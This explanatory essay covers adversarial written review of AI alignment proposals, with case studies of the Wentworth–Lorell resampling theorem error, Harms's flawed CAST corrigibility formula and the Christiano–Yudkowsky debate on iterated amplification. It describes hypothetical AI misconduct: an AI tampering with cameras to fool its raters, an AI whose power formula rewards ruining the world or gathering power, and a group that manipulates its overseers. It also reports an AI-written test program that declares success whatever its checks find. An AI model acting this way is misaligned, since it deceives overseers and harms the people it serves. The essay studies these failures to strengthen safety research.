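# Adversarial Written Review of AI Alignment Proposals

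## What is adversarial written review, and why does alignment research use it?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. An alignment proposal is a plan, formalism or theorem offered toward that goal. In adversarial written review, critics try to show in writing where a proposal fails, and the author can reply. Much of this review takes place in public on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

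A simple proposal might have engineers train a model to predict what a set of cameras would record if an AI carried out a given plan. People watch the predicted footage and rate it, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted footage earns a high rating. The safety argument is that people will give low ratings to harmful outcomes, so the AI will not choose plans that lead to them.

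Engineers can test parts of this today, such as whether the second model's ratings match those of real people. They cannot test the most important part, which is whether the proposal holds for an AI that understands the filmed scene far better than the people rating it. A good result from a weaker model may not carry over to a stronger one. Nobody can safely cause the full failure to study it either, because that would mean losing control of the system.

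A commenter under Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* contrasted alignment research with research on making AI more capable, where revenue gives a fairly objective measure of success and researchers can try again after a failure. Alignment, the commenter wrote, rests on "potentially faulty human judgement". That is too strong for current models, whose behaviour researchers can measure in many ways, but it seems about right for systems nobody has built yet.

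Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar point years earlier, writing that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". Written criticism is meant to supply a feedback loop where experiments cannot. It is quick and inexpensive, but weaker than an experiment because a critic can share the author's mistaken assumptions.

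### Builders and breakers

Alignment researchers often describe the work as a game in which a builder offers a proposal and a breaker looks for a case where it fails. One person can play both roles, and many researchers do so before they publish. The most useful thing a breaker can produce is a counterexample, a specific case that meets the proposal's assumptions but violates its conclusion.

In one possible counterexample to the camera proposal, the predicting model has a more accurate picture of the world than the raters do. One plan available to the AI is to tamper with the cameras, through steps too obscure for the raters to notice, and show the raters invented footage. Invented footage can look better than anything that could really happen, so with every part of the system working as designed, this plan gets the highest rating and the AI picks it.

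The builder might respond by giving the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. The breaker then looks for something the assistants would miss too, such as a fact that the predicting model relies on but no assistant can extract from it.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* divides the game into an early phase, in which plans and objections are very informal, and a late phase, in which both are very formal. The breaker's job is much the same in both phases. A breaker who is unsure how a plan works can ask for details, and one who thinks the plan will fail no matter how the builder fills in the details should give a counterexample if possible.

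How much a counterexample proves depends on what the builder claimed. One coherent failure story, however far-fetched, refutes a claim that the method works in every possible situation. If the builder claimed only that the method will probably work, the breaker also has to argue that the story is likely enough to matter. Counterexamples can also be wrong. For example, a breaker's story might need a computer to run an exact simulation of a world that contains that same computer. That is impossible, so the story fails as told, although a version with a coarser simulation might still work. Details like this make an objection easier to check, so the breaker can be corrected as well as the builder.

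### The feedback loop and its outcomes

For criticism to improve a proposal, five things have to happen:

1. **Someone competent reads the proposal.** Often nobody does, since readers with the right background are scarce, and from outside it is hard to tell an unread proposal from one that readers found sound.
2. **The reader finds an objection.** Readers overlook real flaws. Some texts are also so vague that they contain no definite claim to refute.
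3. **The reader states the objection so that others can check it.** "I doubt this will work" may be a correct judgement, but the author can do nothing with it.
4. **The author accepts or rebuts the objection.** Some authors never answer, and others answer a weaker objection than the one the critic made.
5. **The text and the later work change.** An author can concede a point in the comments and leave the post above them as it was. The next reader then meets the old claim with no warning.

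A failure at the fifth step is easy to miss because the critic was right and the author agreed, so the exchange looks like a success.

An objection can have four outcomes. It may expose a *fatal flaw*, which makes the author withdraw the proposal or the affected part. It may expose a *repairable flaw*, which the author fixes while keeping the main claim; the builder who gives the raters assistants claims to have made this kind of repair. The critic may have *misread* the proposal and attacked something the author never proposed. Or the two may understand each other and still disagree, leaving an *unresolved crux*. A crux is a claim that, once settled, would change at least one side's view. In the camera case, it might be whether the AI could learn to tamper with the cameras before anyone caught it trying.

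These definitions depend on what authors do, which anyone can check in the public record. But if an author refuses to give up a proposal that most readers consider broken, the objection counts as an unresolved crux. A tally of fatal flaws therefore measures authors' willingness to retract as well as the quality of their proposals.

### An early case: the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky's remark about feedback loops comes from a long critique of the Singularity Institute that he posted on LessWrong in May 2012. The institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI. The theory would specify a goal that a machine far more intelligent than people could pursue without harming them.

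Karnofsky made three main objections to the plan. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the institute's safety argument. He admitted he had no tight argument for this, but he quoted a comment about cryptography by Wei Dai, another LessWrong user. Decades of work on security proofs in that field have not stopped researchers from making mistakes in their proofs or proving the wrong thing.

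His second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both kinds of program calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought tools were much safer and saw no reason why advanced AI could not be built as a tool. Finally, he argued that the institute's picture of the future required too many specific things to come true together. He also criticised the organisation itself, citing, among other things, the theft of about $119,000 in 2009, when its annual budget was about $541,000.

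Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, before publication. He replied that he generally agreed the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In the comments under the published critique, the institute's side listed reforms already under way, including regular checks of the bank accounts by three or four people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, wrote there that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation.

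Yudkowsky responded to the tool argument by saying that "tool" was only an English word and that the danger lay in the underlying mathematics. A program that explains plans to people needs some definition of a good explanation, and that definition can go wrong. One commenter offered a counterexample in which a patient asks such a program for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program responds that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and ends his life. The prediction was accurate, and the result meets the request because the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky denied that tools would be much easier to get right, but he did not deny that they might be somewhat safer. Neither man persuaded the other at the time.

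Karnofsky later gave the tool argument less weight, mostly for reasons from outside the exchange. He explained them in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he had gone on to lead. After the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use anything like the tool argument against it, which made him doubt that the distinction between tools and agents mattered much. The rise of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, also made him think agents might be easier to build than tools. He credited MIRI with addressing some of his criticisms of it as an organisation, particularly its lack of focus.

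So the critique led to some repairs and left a crux that later events shifted more than argument did. It also became the most-upvoted article in LessWrong's history, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page. Karnofsky had warned that he might not read all the replies, because anyone with a few minutes could write one and he would get too many to handle.

### Where the reviewing happens

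Karnofsky's post and the replies beneath it are an example of review by *comment thread*, the most common form on the forums. Participation is open to anyone with an account and is voluntary, even for the author.

In a *published dialogue*, two people argue at length and then release the exchange. Conjecture, an AI safety company, held a series of these with people from other organisations. In one, its co-founder Gabriel Alfour and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center argued over Slack on 11 December 2022, and the published version has a summary and a lightly edited transcript. Karnofsky took a different approach in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Soares, of MIRI, had told him in late 2022 that his writing on AI risk left out a central difficulty. After a long exchange, Karnofsky wrote a summary, and the two revised it until both were reasonably happy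 with how it described the difficulty and their disagreement. A critic who works this way is unlikely to misread the other side, but the method takes a lot of both people's time.

A *comparative survey* compares several proposals on the same questions. It can cover work that nobody else has discussed, but usually in less depth than a critique of a single proposal. An *invited review* is written by a named or anonymous reviewer at the request of the proposal's author, a funder or an editor. The invitation takes care of the first step of the loop, since the reviewer has agreed to read the text.

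The Alignment Forum began as an alternative to invited academic review. It opened in beta in July 2018 and officially that October, replacing the older Agent Foundations Forum. The EA Forum's entry on the site quotes its founders, who wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. An online forum seemed more promising because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

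LessWrong is larger and more open than the Alignment Forum. The same team runs both sites, which share accounts and a database. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) explained that the designers wanted newcomers to be able to take part while established researchers had a space for high-level discussion. Every Forum post and comment therefore also appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post or comment reaches the Forum only if someone promotes it.

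The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) sets out the rules for this. At that time the Forum had about 50 to 100 members, who could post and comment without prior approval and promote other people's work. The staff would usually offer membership only after several existing members had become excited about a person's writing, and working on alignment professionally was not enough. Since August 2021 non-members have also been able to submit work directly. A submission appears on LessWrong at once, and the staff promise to accept or reject it for the Forum within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence.

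Being on the Forum is only weak evidence that a proposal is right. The staff choose pieces that fit the Forum, and one sign of fit is that several members are already discussing the piece on LessWrong. Unlike a journal, which sends a paper to reviewers before publishing it, the Forum publishes first, and criticism follows if someone chooses to write it. Some researchers now want review before publication as well. *An Alignment Journal* announces a planned peer-reviewed journal devoted to AI alignment and calls for authors, reviewers and editors.

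The comments under the FAQ include a small failure at the fifth step of the loop. Two readers pointed out that the FAQ's list of introductory readings was out of date, and one of them had found the first item a confusing place to start. The writer agreed, saying they had been meaning to update the list for a while but had not got around to it.

Readers on both sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Users accumulate karma from votes on what they write. LessWrong displays a combined score and a separate one from Forum members; the Forum displays only its own. Votes do not all count equally, which matters if reputation also affects which objections authors take seriously. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last updated in April 2024, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from a user with at least 1,000 karma. A user can also cast a strong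 vote, whose value rises with karma:

| User's karma | Points per strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

One strong vote from a user with 10,000 karma thus cancels ordinary votes from nine newcomers.

Comments also carry a separate vote for agreement. A comment can have +8 karma and −9 agreement, which would suggest that readers valued the objection but thought it mistaken. When LessWrong introduced the system, only the karma vote affected a user's reputation and the order of comments, so an unpopular objection could still appear near the top of a thread if readers thought it worth reading.

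## How are errors in formal proposals found, and how are they missed?

A mathematical claim should be the easiest kind of proposal to review, because one valid counterexample refutes it regardless of the critic's karma or the author's confidence. But somebody still has to look in the right place. Two readers refuted a theorem by John Wentworth and David Lorell about eight weeks after it appeared in August 2025. A formula by Max Harms was meant to describe an AI that accepts correction, but it rewarded the AI for ruining the world. The error stood for 17 months before Harms noticed it.

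### What the resampling theorem claimed

Wentworth and Lorell study how minds with different internal concepts can understand each other. Two people, or a person and an AI, can make identical predictions about everything they observe and still explain those observations with different *latent variables*, which are quantities that nobody observes directly. If an AI's latent variables had no human counterparts, its designers would struggle to tell it what to care about or to check what it was planning.

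In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can guarantee that its latent variable is a function of whatever latent variable another agent uses. Anyone who knew the other agent's variable could then work out the first agent's. Their answer involves two conditions that relate a latent to two observed variables, X₁ and X₂.

*Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ carry no information about each other once you know the latent. If a die has an unknown bias, for example, early rolls help to predict later ones, but only because they reveal the bias. *Redundancy* means that X₁ and X₂ each reveal the latent on their own. For example, any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle may reveal the bicycle's colour. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature is a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium, because either chunk reveals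 the temperature and the chunks are otherwise independent.

Redundancy has a strict version and a loose one. With a *deterministic* natural latent, X₁ and X₂ each determine the latent on their own. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains that "determine" here means leaving almost no uncertainty. A *stochastic* natural latent can stay partly random, as long as X₂ adds no information about it once you know X₁, and vice versa.

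Stochastic latents are easier to test for in data, but deterministic ones give much cleaner guarantees about translation. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one of similar quality exists too. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof. They spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves and posted a proof on 22 August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on this result.

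The proof relied on a smaller result from the day before, in Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Resampling means discarding the latent's value and drawing a new one by looking only at X₂. The new latent automatically satisfies half of stochastic redundancy, because X₁ was not used in the draw and so adds nothing about the new latent once you know X₂. The theorem concerned the other half, which requires that X₂ add almost nothing about the new latent once you know X₁. That seems likely, because X₁ and X₂ held nearly the same information about the original latent.

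Wentworth and Lorell measured how badly a condition fails using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), where P is the actual probability distribution and Q is a version of it that satisfies the condition exactly. The divergence averages the logarithm of P/Q, weighting each outcome by its probability under P, and is zero when P and Q are identical. According to the theorem, if both halves of redundancy hold for the original latent with errors of at most ε, resampling makes one half exact and leaves the other with an error of at most 9ε.

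The proof had three steps:

1. **Shrink the errors.** Replace the latent with a new variable that equals it with some small probability and otherwise takes a constant, uninformative value. Every error in the theorem shrinks by the same factor, so a bound that holds for tiny errors must hold for errors of any size.
2. **Turn divergence into distance.** For nearly equal distributions, the KL divergence is approximately 2Σ(√P − √Q)². This is twice the squared Hellinger distance, an ordinary straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
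3. **Add up the distances.** Three short hops, each of length at most √ε, lead from the resampled distribution to one that satisfies the condition. The total is at most 3√ε, and squaring it gives 9ε.

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* reports a numerical search that seemed to support its result. In the worst cases the authors accepted as real, the error after resampling was about four times the sum of the two original errors. They inferred a bound of about 8ε from this and thought a better proof might lower it to 4ε.

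### An error that scaling could not remove

Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, wrote in an early comment that the first step "feels like magic" and that he was suspicious of it because he could not understand it intuitively, though everything else made sense to him. Wentworth explained that he had been looking for ways to turn one valid latent into another, and that the shrinking construction was basically the first thing he tried. Gillen's comment identified no error, so the authors had nothing to fix yet.

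In October Gillen returned with a definite objection. He and Alfred Harwood had been working through the proof for a project with Dovetail, a research group, and hoped to improve the factor of 9. They found that the Taylor approximation in step 2 was invalid in the situation step 1 creates.

The proof had shown that the probabilities under P and Q become close in absolute terms. The approximation needs their *ratio* to be close to 1, and shrinking both probabilities by the same factor leaves the ratio where it was. Suppose an outcome has probability z under P and 4z under Q, and a second outcome takes up the rest. As z shrinks, P and Q both put nearly all their weight on the second outcome and become almost indistinguishable. The exact divergence is

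z ln(1/4) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − 4z)),

which approaches (3 − ln 4)z, or about 1.61z. The approximation approaches 2(√(4z) − √z)², which is 2z.

| z | Exact KL divergence | Second-order approximation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2263 | 0.2606 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 0.01660 | 0.02046 | 23% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001614 | 0.0002000 | 24% |

Both columns go to zero, but the percentage error rises slightly and levels off at about 24%. When the ratio is actually close to 1, as it is for an outcome with probability 0.50 under P and 0.51 under Q, the approximation is off by less than 0.01%.

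The construction in step 1 multiplies the exact divergence and its approximation by the same number, so it cannot change the percentage error. If shrinking made the approximation exact, the approximation would already have been exact for every pair of distributions. The table shows that it is not, so the argument must be wrong.

A theorem can be true even if its proof is invalid, so Gillen and Harwood's second finding mattered more. They found a distribution for which the error after resampling was more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors, though the theorem allowed at most 9 times. They posted the code with the objection, so Wentworth and Lorell could run it.

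Both pairs of researchers had seen cases like this before and dismissed them. Wentworth and Lorell's search had turned up similar counterexamples, with almost all the probability on one outcome, which they put down to numerical error. Gillen was "totally convinced" of the same thing and spent a full day looking for the bug in his code. By then he and Harwood had checked the proof carefully and felt confident of every step, which led them to discount good evidence against it.

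They were not being careless, though, because ordinary numerical software does make rounding errors when probabilities are extremely small, and theirs had occasionally done so. They became sure only after switching to a symbolic algebra library, and even that sometimes lost precision without warning. They persisted because they wanted numerical support for a tighter bound before trying to prove one.

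### From "fatal flaw" to a new proof

The authors replied that they would spend the day on the problem and post numbered updates. In Update 0, they partly defended the proof. They argued that the flaw was "not obviously" fatal because the troublesome term in the expansion is multiplied by a probability that goes to zero, so the term vanishes. The term does vanish, but this does not help, because the terms that the proof kept vanish at the same rate. In the example above, the approximation is off by 0.39z, and the quantity it approximates is only 1.61z.

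By Update 1 they had run the code and accepted that the approximation needs a ratio near 1. In Update 2 they strengthened the counterexample. With some probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹⁰, the ratio of errors grew in proportion to a parameter they could raise without limit, so replacing 9 with 100 or a million would not save the theorem. In Update 3 they put the probability at more than 80% that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

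A reader later suggested that KL divergence causes so much trouble here because it weights outcomes by whichever distribution comes first. If an outcome has probability 10⁻⁹⁰ under P and 0.01 under Q, D(P‖Q) is only about 0.01, because P gives the outcome almost no weight. D(Q‖P) is about 2.0, and it keeps rising if the outcome becomes rarer under P. The theorem assumed small errors weighted by the original distribution but drew a conclusion about an error weighted by the resampled one, which could be dominated by an outcome that was negligible under the original.

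The first idea for a repair, in Update 4, was to judge a latent only by what it predicts about observable things. Gillen pointed out that this would make redundancy trivial. Both distributions in that comparison make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, so the error would always be zero. The authors agreed that this version did not work for redundancy.

At this point Gillen, the critic, was more hopeful about the theory than its authors were, and he also doubted that they needed a new measure. He had spent much of a week looking for counterexamples to the larger theorem, about deterministic latents, and had found none. In his tests the best deterministic latent was never more than twice as bad as the best stochastic one, and he expected the theorem to hold.

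Updates 5 to 7 pursued another idea, called chainability. If you force a distribution to satisfy one condition and then another, the errors from imposing each condition separately bound the combined error. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general version. After an evening's exchange with a language model, the authors proved chainability for the two redundancy conditions. The new result was useful but did not restore the lost theorem, because its average is still taken over the original distribution.

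On 31 October 2025 Lorell posted a proof that restores the claim with a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with the midpoint between them and averages the two results. For the pair of distributions above, it is about 0.0035 in either order. Its square root is a true distance, so the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third. The hopping argument from step 3 therefore works without steps 1 and 2.

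In the new theorem, resampling makes one half of redundancy exact and leaves the other with an error of at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², where ε₁ and ε₂ are the original errors. If both equal ε, the bound is 9ε, as in the theorem that failed. The new theorem also shows that resampling approximately preserves mediation, which the old one did not cover.

One reader tested the new theorem by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write programs to search for counterexamples. The programs found none, but he said he had not read the code. The more thorough search treats every probability below 10⁻¹⁰ as 10⁻¹⁰, so it would have missed the kind of case that made the old theorem's error ratio grow without limit. The first program ends with a message that all examples verify the theorem, whatever its checks found. These flaws don't suggest that the new proof is wrong, but they mean the search added little evidence for it.

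The original theorem about KL divergence is false, but the idea that resampling approximately conserves redundancy holds under the new measure. Lorell was unsure whether he and Wentworth should switch all their work to the new measure. They had used KL divergence in nearly everything, and he wanted a more principled reason to change than that this proof required it.

The larger theorem also remained unproven. *Natural Latents* states its core results for deterministic latents from the start, so the error does not obviously affect them. But there was no longer any assurance that a stochastic latent found in data could be replaced by a deterministic one with little loss.

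Gillen and Harwood kept working on that problem and showed that two crude deterministic latents are always available. One copies X₁ or X₂, which works well when the two are closely related. The other is a constant, which works well when they are nearly independent. In numerical tests, the better of these was never more than about twice as bad as the best stochastic latent, but they had not yet proved that no stochastic latent could do much better.

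Wentworth and Lorell have edited the title of their August 2025 theorem to warn readers that one step was invalid and that they could not repair it. In the same edit, they announce a new proof from a year later, which the list of later posts under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* dates to 11 August 2026. If the new proof holds, the 80% estimate was too pessimistic. By early October 2026, though, it had been public for only about eight weeks, about as long as the first resampling theorem lasted.

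### A formula that rewarded ruin

A *corrigible* AI lets people modify it or switch it off, and it helps them notice its mistakes. In June 2024 Harms, a MIRI researcher who did this work independently of his employer, published an agenda called CAST ("corrigibility as singular target"). In its overview, *0. CAST*, he argued that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. An AI that also aims to cure cancer has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not do so once it was off.

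In one part of the agenda, posted on 9 June 2024, Harms tried to express corrigibility mathematically. He began with a person's *power*, meaning how far the world responds to her actions. In his example, Alice is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and she orders her favourite 90% of the time. If her servants bring the dish she ordered 70% of the time, her power is about 31. Perfectly reliable servants raise it to about 57. But if the servants ignore her orders, read her body language and always bring her favourite, her power is zero, even though she gets pizza every day. Harms wanted this result because her choices no longer make any difference.

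To get it, he subtracted a baseline. The formula is easiest to follow if we assume that each action expresses one set of values exactly and that the AI can bring about any outcome it likes. Draw two sets of values, v and w, independently and at random. Then

power = the average of [v's rating of the outcome when the person holds w but acts on v] − [v's rating of the outcome when the person holds w and acts on w].

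The first term looks odd because the person acts against her own values. Harms included this mismatch so that the AI would get credit for responding to her actions, not for reading her mind. The second term is the baseline. The AI should increase the person's power, so it looks for a policy that maximizes the difference between the two terms.

Harms reasoned in 2024 that the best policy would be obedience. Obeying the person's actions makes the first term large, and in the second term the AI sees only w, so it cannot work against v in particular. He missed that the AI can tell when it is in the second term, because there the person's actions always match her values. The AI can also do harm without knowing v, by choosing an outcome that almost any values would rate as terrible.

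Suppose a person has one of two equally likely sets of values. Each set gives 1 to its own best outcome, 0 to the other's best outcome and −100 to a ruined world. An obedient AI always delivers the best outcome for the values her action expresses. A second AI does the same when her action conflicts with her true values, but ruins the world when her action matches them.

| Policy | v and w are the same | v and w differ | Average |
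|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every action | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruin the world when action and values match | −100 − (−100) = 0 | 1 − (−100) = 101 | 50.5 |

The ruinous policy scores about a hundred times as much. When v and w are the same, the two terms cancel, so the ruin never lowers the score. When they differ, subtracting the ruined world's negative rating raises the score. A worse ruin would raise it further, so if the ruined world rated −1,000, the policy would score 500.5. In reality, people's actions mostly do match their values, so the AI would usually ruin the world. Harms noted that such an AI would seek out whatever people with typical values find repugnant, which could include torture.

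Harms's full corrigibility score multiplied the gain in power by a measure of how little the AI had altered people's values. That discourages brainwashing, but it doesn't protect against an AI that leaves people's values alone and destroys the things they value.

### Why Harms rejected the obvious patch

Harms withdrew the formula on 19 November 2025 in the essay *Serious Flaws in CAST*. The obvious fix is to delete the subtracted term. In the example, obedience then scores 1 and the ruinous policy scores −49.5, so the ranking reverses.

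Harms still distrusted the result. If a person's action does not make her wishes clear, the patched formula rewards the AI for serving whatever values are typical or simple. More resources and influence would help the AI serve most sets of values, so it might gather power while it waited for clearer instructions. It would also have a reason to help the person express herself, which is good, but an AI that accumulates power whenever its orders are vague is not corrigible. The patch also removes the subtracted term, which was there so that a score of zero would mean powerlessness. Without that term, an AI that ignores everyone can get a perfect score if all sets of values rate some outcome at 1.

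He also considered a patch that keeps the subtraction but draws the person's true values separately from the values behind her action, so that the two no longer always match in the second term. In the two-value example, obedience then scores 0.5 and the ruinous policy 0.25. Harms objected that this version was more complex, still had the minus sign and did not clearly capture what power means.

An addition to the example supports his worry about the minus sign. Suppose each set of values has another favourite outcome, also worth 1 to itself but −100 to the other set. An AI that always delivers this outcome gives the person what she asked for and scores 50.5, so it gains by harming interests she doesn't share.

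Harms discarded the formula, keeping it only as a cautionary tale. He wrote that the most important lesson was not to trust his own mathematics. By the definitions used here, the flaw was fatal to the formula but not to CAST, since Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than human values.

In the same essay, Harms retreats on two less formal points because other people changed his mind. CAST had relied on the image of a basin, in which an almost corrigible AI helps its developers make it fully corrigible, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Gillen convinced Harms that this image hides a difficulty, because a small improvement in corrigibility might require building a completely different kind of system. Gillen and Wentworth also persuaded him that, without a much better theory, developers would soon stop seeing the signs of remaining flaws. Conversation was enough to expose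 these two problems, but Harms found the error in the formula only when he worked through a toy problem that a LessWrong user, Towards_Keeperhood, had asked him about.

### Seventeen months without an objection

In his defence, Harms wrote that none of the other researchers who read his work seemed to have noticed the error either. But he added that few people had examined the mathematics and that, as far as he knew, no other MIRI researcher had vetted it seriously.

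The 2024 post had come close to identifying the problem. Harms observed that an AI could raise the score by making some outcomes worse by the standards of other possible values. He called this "somewhat worrying", singled out the subtracted term and said it probably needed more thought. He also warned that the formalism was "assuredly wrong" and that he did not expect to see all its flaws. The warnings were honest, but they may have made readers less inclined to check the formula closely, since they had already been told it was wrong.

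Some readers did study the formula. Harms had already admitted that the term protecting people's values would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy with them. One reader added that it would also stop the AI from defending people against manipulation by others, and Harms agreed that the term was inadequate. In November 2025 another reader asked why the AI would not push everyone into ordering pizza, if pizza is the easiest thing to provide. Harms answered that if everyone orders pizza regardless of their values, the formula's two terms are equal and power is zero. This answer was right, and it made the subtraction look sound. None of the examples so far had involved an AI that behaves differently when actions and values match.

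The number of readers is unknown, but the votes suggest the mathematical part attracted the least interest. In the list of links under *0. CAST*, the post with the formula has 26 points, the fewest of the agenda's six chapters. The chapter on intuitions about corrigibility has 76, and the essay withdrawing the formula has 109. The overview thanks nine people for feedback or collaboration without indicating which parts they read. One admirer wrote that he thought about the sequence more than about all of LessWrong's other posts from 2024 combined, but that he had paid little attention to the formalism because he did not see why it would matter for current ways of building AI.

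*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) brought the agenda to a wider audience of machine-learning researchers in June 2025, when the error was a year old and still unnoticed. Four months later, Harms said that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility, according to a summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin. If that is right, very few people had a professional reason to check his formula.

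### The two cases in the feedback loop

| Step | Resampling theorem | CAST formula |
|---|---|---|
| Someone competent reads it | Gillen and Harwood, who wanted a tighter bound | A few readers, with no serious vetting by MIRI colleagues that Harms knew of |
| The reader finds an objection | After about eight weeks | After just over 17 months, when Harms found it himself |
| Others can check the objection | Yes, through an invalid step and runnable code | Yes, through a specific policy and a few lines of algebra |
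| The author responds | A partial defence, then agreement | Harms withdrew the formula |
| Text and later work change | New proofs and a warning in the title of the larger theorem | Warnings on the old posts, no replacement formula |

The last three steps went well in both cases. Neither set of authors disputed the counterexample for long, and both warned later readers. Harms apologised to anyone he had misled and marked the old posts so that nobody would assume the formula was correct.

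The delay came in the first two steps, and it was longer for the simpler error. The mistake in the resampling proof was subtle enough that two careful readers had approved every step. The CAST mistake can be shown in a four-cell table, yet it lasted about nine times as long. The most likely explanation is that Gillen and Harwood needed the theorem for their own work, so they had to know exactly how good its bound was. Nobody needed the CAST formula in a comparable way until Harms had to apply it in response to Towards_Keeperhood's question. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and this comparison leaves out errors that nobody has found.

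In both cases, calculation revealed an error that reading had missed. Gillen's early suspicion and Harms's own note about the subtracted term pointed to roughly the right places, but neither of them pursued the problem until a specific example made it clear. The examples can be simple. A calculator is enough to compare the exact and approximate divergence for probabilities of 1% and 4%, and Harms's formula fails with only two sets of values.

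A commenter under Harms's retraction proposed a way to give readers a reason to do the calculations. An author with a broken formalism could first publish the idea and the hopes behind it, then announce that it is dangerously flawed and ask readers to find the problem before looking at the answer. The commenter thought more broken ideas should be presented this way, because people rarely get practice at attacking ambitious theoretical work.

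## What happens when the proposal is an informal plan?

An informal plan is written in ordinary prose, with parts that the author hopes to fill in later. Its critics have nothing as definite to work with as the theorem that Gillen and Harwood could run code against, or the formula of his own that Harms could break with two sets of values. Paul Christiano's *iterated amplification* is a well-documented example of such a plan. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over it in public in 2018, and other researchers were still arguing over it in 2026.

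### How iterated amplification would work

The camera proposal breaks down when the AI understands more than its raters. Christiano's idea is to raise the raters' ability along with the AI's, so that the overseer stays ahead of the model in training. A critic's summary, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, describes a repeating cycle:

1. **Start small.** Take a person, H, and a weak model, A₀, that H has reason to trust.
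2. **Amplify.** H splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to many copies of A₀ and combines the answers. The group is slow, but it can do more than H or A₀ alone.
3. **Distil.** Train a new model, A₁, to do quickly what the whole group does.
4. **Repeat.** Put copies of A₁ in the group with H, train A₂ to do what the new group does, and so on.

Suppose A₀ can only add two numbers. H can add four numbers with three copies of A₀: two each add a pair, and the third adds the results. A₁ learns to add four numbers in one step. H can then add 16 numbers with five copies of A₁, and 256 with 17 copies of A₂. The range grows quickly, though nobody has to do a difficult sum.

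Christiano compared the process to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo improves on its first guess at a move by searching ahead, then trains itself to predict the result of that search. Yudkowsky argued that there is an important difference, because the rules of Go determine who won and so can be used to correct the program if its training goes wrong, while a group answering open-ended questions has only its own opinion to go by. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

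### Can safe parts make an unsafe whole?

Yudkowsky wrote up his objections in March 2018. MIRI published them in May as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking his own misunderstanding of the plan. His general complaint was that Christiano could answer any one objection, but the answer seemed to make another problem worse. Yudkowsky had never seen a version of the plan that dealt with all the problems at once.

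One objection was that a system made of safe parts can be unsafe. If thousands of kind people each operated one small part of a computer by hand, following written rules, and none of them understood the program, it could do harm without any of them noticing. Yudkowsky feared that iterated amplification would produce something similar, a bureaucracy of workers who each live for one day and pass on messages without understanding the whole task.

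This counterexample disproves the claim that safe parts always make a safe whole, which Christiano had not made and Yudkowsky did not expect him to defend. Christiano replied that systems become unsafe through specific optimization pressures, processes that search for whatever scores well and may settle on something harmful. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful searching, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that if the group did start such a search, its members' good intentions would not make it safe.

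To refute this narrower idea, a critic would need an example of a group that follows Christiano's rules and still ends up searching for something harmful. Yudkowsky came closest with a group so large that it behaves like an evolutionary algorithm, evolving outputs that its members approve of. He expected such a group to find ways of manipulating its members. Christiano could accept the example because he wanted to exclude that kind of search. But he had only partial ideas for detecting such a search, so nobody could check whether a given group followed the rules.

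A commenter soon mistook one of Christiano's goals for a claim. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment, had summarised Christiano's reply as saying that there is "no optimization pressure to be unaligned". The commenter took this to mean that Christiano thought he had removed the pressure, and wrote that this was why they did not trust him "to not destroy the world". Christiano answered that removing it was his goal, and listed three sources of pressure that he was still struggling with. His answer corrected the misreading, but it also left critics less to attack, because a counterexample cannot refute a goal.

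### Can people divide hard thinking into short pieces?

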